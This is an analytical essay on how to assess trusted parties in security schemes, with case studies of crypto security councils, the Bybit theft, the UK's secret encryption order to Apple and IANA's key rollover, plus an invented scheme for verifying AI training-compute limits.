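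Most petitions decided this way have ended in removal. But the Ombudsperson covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, and depends on governments to share their secret evidence. The first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, later became an ICC judge. In August 2025 the US put her on its own sanctions list, citing her part in authorising an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. She can petition the US government or go to court, but the US has no equivalent of the Ombudsperson.

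A set provider could copy the main features with little effort. It would tell excluded depositors why it excluded them and which company's data it used, and let them respond to a reviewer it can't remove. If the reviewer recommended approval, the deposit would join the set after a week unless the provider published a reason for refusing. The reviewer would see the depositor's evidence in confidence, and would become one more party that must be trusted.

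### Several providers or one list

According to 0xbow, the original plan for privacy pools was for users to subscribe to providers of their choice. EthSystems' *Proof of Innocence (Association Set Proofs)* calls having multiple neutral providers "non-negotiable" for ordinary users, because an institution that insists on one provider gives that provider the power to exclude them. Banks dealing with each other can settle such disagreements by contract.

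Requiring only one approval is open to the objection that criminals will go to whichever provider asks the fewest questions, and that providers who depend on depositors' fees will compete to ask fewer. The objection is much weaker if the recipient of the money requires several approvals. The table uses the filter from the earlier example and assumes that providers make mistakes independently.

| Approval needed from | Honest deposits excluded | Illicit deposits admitted |
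|---|---|---|
| The only provider | 198 | 5 |
| Either of two | 4 | 10 |
| Both of two | 392 | Fewer than 1 |
| Any two of three | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Either of two, if one approves everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Any two of three, if one approves everyone | 4 | 10 |

Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of mistake, and one lax provider does only modest damage. Two lax providers would defeat the requirement, so recipients or their regulator still have to choose which providers' approvals count. The gain also disappears if all three providers buy their data from the same analytics firm, since they would then wrongly flag the same 198 people.

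Regulators have good reasons to prefer a single list. A bank needs to know whom it may not pay, especially in the United States, where OFAC can fine a company that unknowingly dealt with a sanctioned person. Sanctions also work poorly if the target can find one intermediary that ignores them. And a public authority can at least face a lawsuit or lose an election. These arguments are convincing for the names a government has listed, but they don't justify letting one company decide which other addresses belong to those people, since that is a question of fact that firms can disagree about and get wrong.

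A sensible scheme would apply the official list of the relevant country without exceptions and use several providers for everything else. An exclusion based only on an official entry should end the day the government removes that entry. A flag based on a provider's inference should lapse after, say, 30 days unless the provider gives the depositor a reason. This leaves time to freeze the proceeds of a recent theft without making every suspicion a permanent ban.

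Providers should also publish their criteria, such as how many payments can separate a deposit from a theft before they ignore the connection. Criminals will read these criteria too, so a provider may want to show its detailed detection methods only to the reviewer.

A regulator that licenses providers should measure wrongful exclusions as well as missed criminals. In the example with one provider, an auditor who investigated 50 randomly chosen excluded deposits would expect to find that about 34 were honest.

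## Checking a whole scheme for common control and capture

Set providers that buy their data from the same analytics firm are less independent than they look. The same can be true of trusted parties of different kinds. A reviewer who examines the trustees, the devices and the agency separately may find each acceptable but miss that one firm can direct them all.

Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, split its keys among several servers. Its user agreement described them as "incapable of one-person control", according to a Singapore judgment quoted by the Fantom Foundation. But Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. After Chinese police detained him in May 2023, the rest of the team could not reach the servers, and unauthorised withdrawals took more than $130 million. A security researcher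 told DL News that anyone could easily have discovered Multichain's reliance on a single cloud account or company.

To account for common control, let C(x) be the set of trusted parties that x can direct, including x itself. A group can break a guarantee if its members' sets together contain enough parties to break it. The size of the smallest such group is a more accurate count of how many must collude than the size of the smallest breaking coalition when the listed parties are treated as independent.

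A scheme can be captured by fewer people than its approval threshold suggests. Optimism is a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for its security, and ten of the 13 members of its security council could reverse a false record of who owned what. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation behind Optimism could nevertheless have stolen everything with the help of four members. The foundation would have switched the system to a mode that restricts who can dispute records, bribed the four to do nothing, posted a false record and waited seven days. Requiring all 13 signatures would have made this easier, because the foundation would have had to bribe only one member.

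### Appointment and funding

Anyone with the power to appoint or dismiss a trusted party can use it to choose someone compliant or remove someone who isn't. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reviews five councils whose members hold keys that can replace a blockchain's software. At Taiko, the company chose all the members, some of whom are its employees. Scroll's team chose independent experts. They often found mistakes in the team's guides for checking upgrades, and once found a wrongly set permission in an upgrade itself. The team later dissolved the council on its own. L2BEAT argues that users should have voted on this, with at least 30 days' notice instead of the usual seven.

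Arbitrum's token holders elect its 12 council members, six at a time, for one-year terms. L2BEAT thinks elections like these do most to protect a council from capture, although anyone rich enough can buy votes by buying tokens.

The rules for appointing and dismissing members show whether someone could capture a committee by controlling its membership. Other warning signs are terms that all end together and a sudden change of members before a controversial decision. Inaction is harder to interpret. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council must sign to veto a proposal, so four can prevent a veto by staying silent. L2BEAT points out that nobody can tell whether a silent member objected to the veto or was unavailable. A scheme can require absent members to give a reason, but a captured member can invent one.

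Funding influences a party more slowly, as the party starts to avoid decisions that would upset its main funder. For example, an audit firm may hope to win its next contract from the company whose software it is judging. Published accounts show what the firm has received but not what it hopes to get, so members should also declare bids and job offers. A useful test is whether the party could keep operating for a year without its largest funder.

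### Secret orders: the UK government and Apple

Advanced Data Protection is an optional Apple feature that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even if a court orders it to. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to keep or create the means of carrying out surveillance warrants. Computer Weekly describes a later court filing, based on "assumed facts", in which the order covered all data that Apple's customers stored on iCloud, not just data protected by Advanced Data Protection.

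The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* forbids recipients of such a notice to reveal that it exists without the government's permission. The public first learned of the order from the Washington Post. In February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the United Kingdom. The change affected ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Existing users there would have to switch the feature off to keep their accounts. Apple kept it everywhere else.

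The British government refused to confirm or deny the order for almost two years, even though it was widely known. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, recount what happened in the meantime. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued another order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the judges that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General, but had not let it discuss the matter in detail with Congress.

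On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) explains that the government had undermined its own argument for secrecy. The judges inferred that it had authorised officials to brief the press, and it had also let Apple brief the American administration. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They will hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

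In this case, the sign of legal compulsion was the disappearance of a security feature in one country. The sign existed only because Apple held no keys, so it could not quietly hand over the data and had to change a product that millions of people could see. A trustee who holds a share of a decryption key, however, can obey a secret order without any visible change.

The law limits these orders. The government must consult the recipient and consider cost and feasibility, and a notice lapses after two years unless the government renews or adds to it. According to the text published by GUARDINT, a senior judge can also refuse to approve a notice, but must give written reasons. These safeguards may work well, but a foreign scheme's users can't check them. Moving trustees abroad is only a partial remedy, because the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also allows notices to people outside the United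 Kingdom. A reviewer should therefore ask where each trustee lives and also which governments can reach them through an office, a bank account or a parent company.

### Control of updates

A supplier that can change everyone's software can bypass a threshold without corrupting anyone. On 21 February 2025 thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve each large transfer. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how they first broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web page the signers used. The thieves changed the page to display a routine transfer while asking the signers' devices to approve a different one. The signers approved it without checking the details on those devices. Investigators found the altered code on every computer used to sign, according to The Block's *Lazarus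 appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

The devices that hold keys raise the same problem. Bankless reproduces a November 2022 assurance from Ledger, a maker of such devices, that a firmware update could not extract a customer's keys. In May 2023 Ledger's support team tweeted that it had always been possible to write firmware that could extract keys, and that customers had always trusted the company not to do so. CoinDesk's *Ledger Continues to Defend Recovery System* (2023) reports that the company later deleted the tweet. There is no suggestion that Ledger ever released such firmware, but a reviewer should consider what a maker could do as well as what it promises.

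A reviewer can detect update authority by listing every program and device that more than one trustee uses and finding out who signs its updates. A device that installs updates without its owner's approval is a clear warning sign. A web page that trustees load each time they use it is another, since its supplier can serve an altered version on a single visit.

### The cost of leaving

A party that users can't easily replace can raise its price, relax its security or drop its product. Computers around the world use a single root key to check that internet addresses are genuine. IANA, which manages the key, kept it in devices from one maker. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that this maker was leaving the business and had no successor product. No other viable device had the highest security certification, and IANA's devices couldn't transfer the key to another maker's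 hardware.

IANA therefore had to replace the key as well as the devices. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that IANA retired a new key it had generated in 2023 and made another on a different maker's devices in 2024. Computers began to rely on the replacement on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), three and a half years after the announcement. IANA had planned to change the key anyway, so the maker's departure did not cause the whole delay. Using devices that refuse to export a key was reasonable, because this also stops a thief from copying it, but it meant that the maker's commercial decision determined what IANA had to do next.

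A reviewer should ask when a customer last left, how long it took and what it cost, even if the contract promises that customers can leave at any time. If nobody has ever left, a trial move with dummy data will show the time and cost.

### An invented scheme, counted twice

In an invented scheme, four countries agree to limit the computing power a developer may use to train one AI model. One company makes all the chips, and each chip counts its own operations and signs the count. Developers prove in zero knowledge that the counts for each training run add up to less than the limit. They also deposit detailed logs, encrypted with a key that five trustees share. Any three trustees can open the logs after an accident or a serious accusation. A joint agency decides which chip models the agreement covers and publishes the list.

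On paper, it takes three of the five trustees to read the logs improperly. The reviewer asks who employs the trustees and finds that two work for the agency. If the agency can direct both, it needs only one more. The reviewer then checks the devices that hold the key shares. All five come from the same manufacturer, which can install updates remotely. The manufacturer can copy all five shares with one update and then read every log by itself. It can also erase the shares, which would leave investigators unable to read any of the logs.

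The other guarantees were weak from the start. The chip maker can sign false counts, and the agency can leave a friendly developer's chips off the list. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such hardware to a flight recorder, which the maker seals and an independent investigator opens. Sokolov accepts that this moves trust to the maker and to whoever checks the evidence.

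The designers make these changes:

1. They appoint seven trustees and require five to open a log. Three countries supply two trustees each and the fourth supplies one. The agency employs none of them, and a different body in each country, such as a court or a national academy, makes the appointments.
2. Each country uses its own make of device, from a maker that no other participating government can easily order about. Each country also compiles and reviews the trustees' software itself.
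3. A separate inspectorate estimates the computing done at each data centre from its electricity use, and compares the result with the chips' counts.
4. The agency or an outside panel can add a chip model to the list, but both must agree to remove one or leave out a model that either has proposed.

Using one make of device per country can be safer than mixing makes. Suppose a government can compel both the two trustees in its country and a device maker. If the maker supplies two trustees elsewhere, the government controls four shares and needs only one more. If the maker instead supplies the two trustees the government can already compel, the government still controls only two shares.

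The table treats a country's trustees, device maker and government as one party after the redesign.

| Guarantee | On paper | After tracing control | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs stay secret | 3 trustees | 1, the device maker | 3 countries |
| Investigators can open the logs | 3 trustees can block them | 1, the device maker | 2 countries can block them |
| The reported total is true | 1, the chip maker | 1, the chip maker | 2 for a large overrun, 1 for a small one |
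| The list leaves out no chip that it should cover | 1, the agency | 1, the agency | 2, the agency and the panel |

Two countries can still block an investigation, because it fails if three of the seven shares are missing. With five trustees in five countries, each using a different make of device, it would take three countries either to block an investigation or to read the logs, but only four countries have signed the agreement. Electricity use is also a rough measure. If the estimate can be wrong by 20 per cent, the chip maker alone can still hide an overrun of 10 per cent. The owner of a data centre might also tamper with its chips, so the inspectorate needs the right to open machines.

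### What the measures cost

The trustees may struggle to find four separate device makers, given that IANA found only one viable product with the certification it wanted. A participant in the discussion of *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* (Mitchell, 2023) suggested buying from several makers if the functions IANA needed were standard enough. The trustees might have to accept a lower certification to get devices from independent makers, and each additional make needs its own tests and trained staff.

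Delaying updates and logging them publicly gives outsiders time to find a malicious change. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* calls for users to have at least seven days to leave before an upgrade that doesn't come from a security council. Arbitrum's normal procedure takes about 17 days. But a delay also leaves known flaws unfixed for longer, and a public repair can show attackers where those flaws are. Taiko's council encrypts emergency upgrades until they take effect, so its members can inspect them in advance but outsiders can't. The invented scheme could do the same, setting a higher threshold for emergency upgrades and publishing them the next day.

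If trustees in different countries independently compile the same source code and compare fingerprints of the results, they can detect a supplier that has tampered with the finished program. This comparison won't reveal errors in the source code itself, so to catch those the designers also need programs written by separate teams, which could double the development cost, and a rule for what happens when the programs disagree.

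Separate appointing bodies are slow and may leave seats empty. If two of the seven seats were vacant, all five remaining trustees would have to cooperate, so an outgoing trustee should stay for a few months if no successor is ready. Appointing bodies also need technical advice, since L2BEAT credits members who can check an upgrade themselves with much of the councils' resistance to deception.

Developers need a right to move their data, but that right should not free them from the limit. If the countries replace the agency or a device maker, developers should be able to deposit their records with the successor in a standard format. The old trustees can decrypt the existing logs under supervision and encrypt them again with a new key, so the old key never has to leave its device. But the logs are readable on at least one machine during this process.

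Expiry dates take less work, and whoever wants to keep a power must justify it again. Appointments, emergency powers and exemptions should end unless someone renews them. Optimism's foundation can pause the blockchain on its own, but the pause ends after six months and the foundation can't repeat it without the council's approval. The council can also end a pause early. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how Scroll instead let a minority of its council lift a pause. Renewals can become a formality, and forgetting one can stop the scheme, so someone has to track the dates.

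The designers should also write a plan for a breach that names who can stop the scheme from accepting proofs, who preserves the evidence, who must be notified within a day, and who pays for the damage. Councils that check things carefully take at least 24 hours on average to act, so one person or organisation needs the power to pause the scheme immediately for a limited time. Stolen money may also be hard to recover. Investigators had recovered or frozen only $40 million of the $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit when Communications of the ACM described the case.

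### Whether to remove trusted parties or regulate them

*The Trustless Manifesto*, which Vitalik Buterin and two colleagues published in November 2025, argues for designing protocols without trusted parties. Its three rules are that no protocol should depend on a secret held by one actor other than the user, an intermediary nobody can replace, or a result nobody can check. The first version of the invented scheme breaks all three rules because a single device maker can obtain the trustees' key, developers can't replace the chip maker, and outsiders can't verify a chip's count.

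Supporters of regulation reply that someone has to correct mistakes, and that a named institution with legal duties is easier to correct than code or an anonymous operator. A British government spokesperson made a similar argument to Martin about the Apple case, saying that matters of public safety should be decided by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The argument has some merit, since British voters had no say in Apple's decisions to introduce the feature and later withdraw it, but voters also can't judge a government's order if the law keeps it secret.

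The courts were of some use in the Multichain case because Fantom, which had lost money on the bridge, had a registered company to sue. If the operators had been an anonymous group, Fantom might have had nobody to sue. Fantom won about $2.19 million in damages and wanted the court to appoint a liquidator, but the judgment came only after the money was gone. According to DL News, the judge made no finding on whether Multichain had taken part in a fraud.

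In the invented scheme, regulation works best for the list of chips. If the agency leaves out a model, competitors will notice and can ask a court to put it back, so the harm is usually reversible. Deciding which chips matter also takes judgement that code can't supply. Regulation works much less well if three countries secretly read a developer's logs, because the developer may never find out and a court can't undo the disclosure.

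The case for removing people is weaker if the code might be wrong. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compares a system that runs on code alone with one in which six of eight council members can overrule the code. He assumes that each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If p is the chance that the code fails, the chance that the whole system fails is

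- p without the council;
- 0.0381p + 0.0000234 with it.

The first term in the second line is the chance that the code fails and at least three members fail too, leaving too few to correct it. The second term is the chance that six or more members fail and impose a wrong answer. The two lines are equal when p is about 0.000024, or one in 41,000. The council is therefore worth keeping unless the code is less likely than that to fail, which few designers of new systems can honestly claim.

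Buterin warns that real council members are not independent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that one device maker captures all eight members and imposes a wrong answer. The council is then worth keeping only if the code has more than about a 1 per cent chance of failing. Common control therefore weakens the case for human oversight as well as for threshold keys. Buterin calls it a mistake to remove a council too soon, a more cautious position than the manifesto's rules suggest.

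For the invented scheme, this favours keeping a group that can reject a proof if someone finds an error in the code, as long as its members don't share devices or an employer. It doesn't justify giving that group the logs. Each developer could keep its own logs and publish only a commitment to them. After an accident, a court could order the developer to produce the logs, and the commitment would reveal any later changes. This would remove the trustees and their device makers from the scheme. A developer might destroy the logs and accept the punishment, so the penalty for failing to produce them would have to be at least as severe as the penalty for exceeding the limit.
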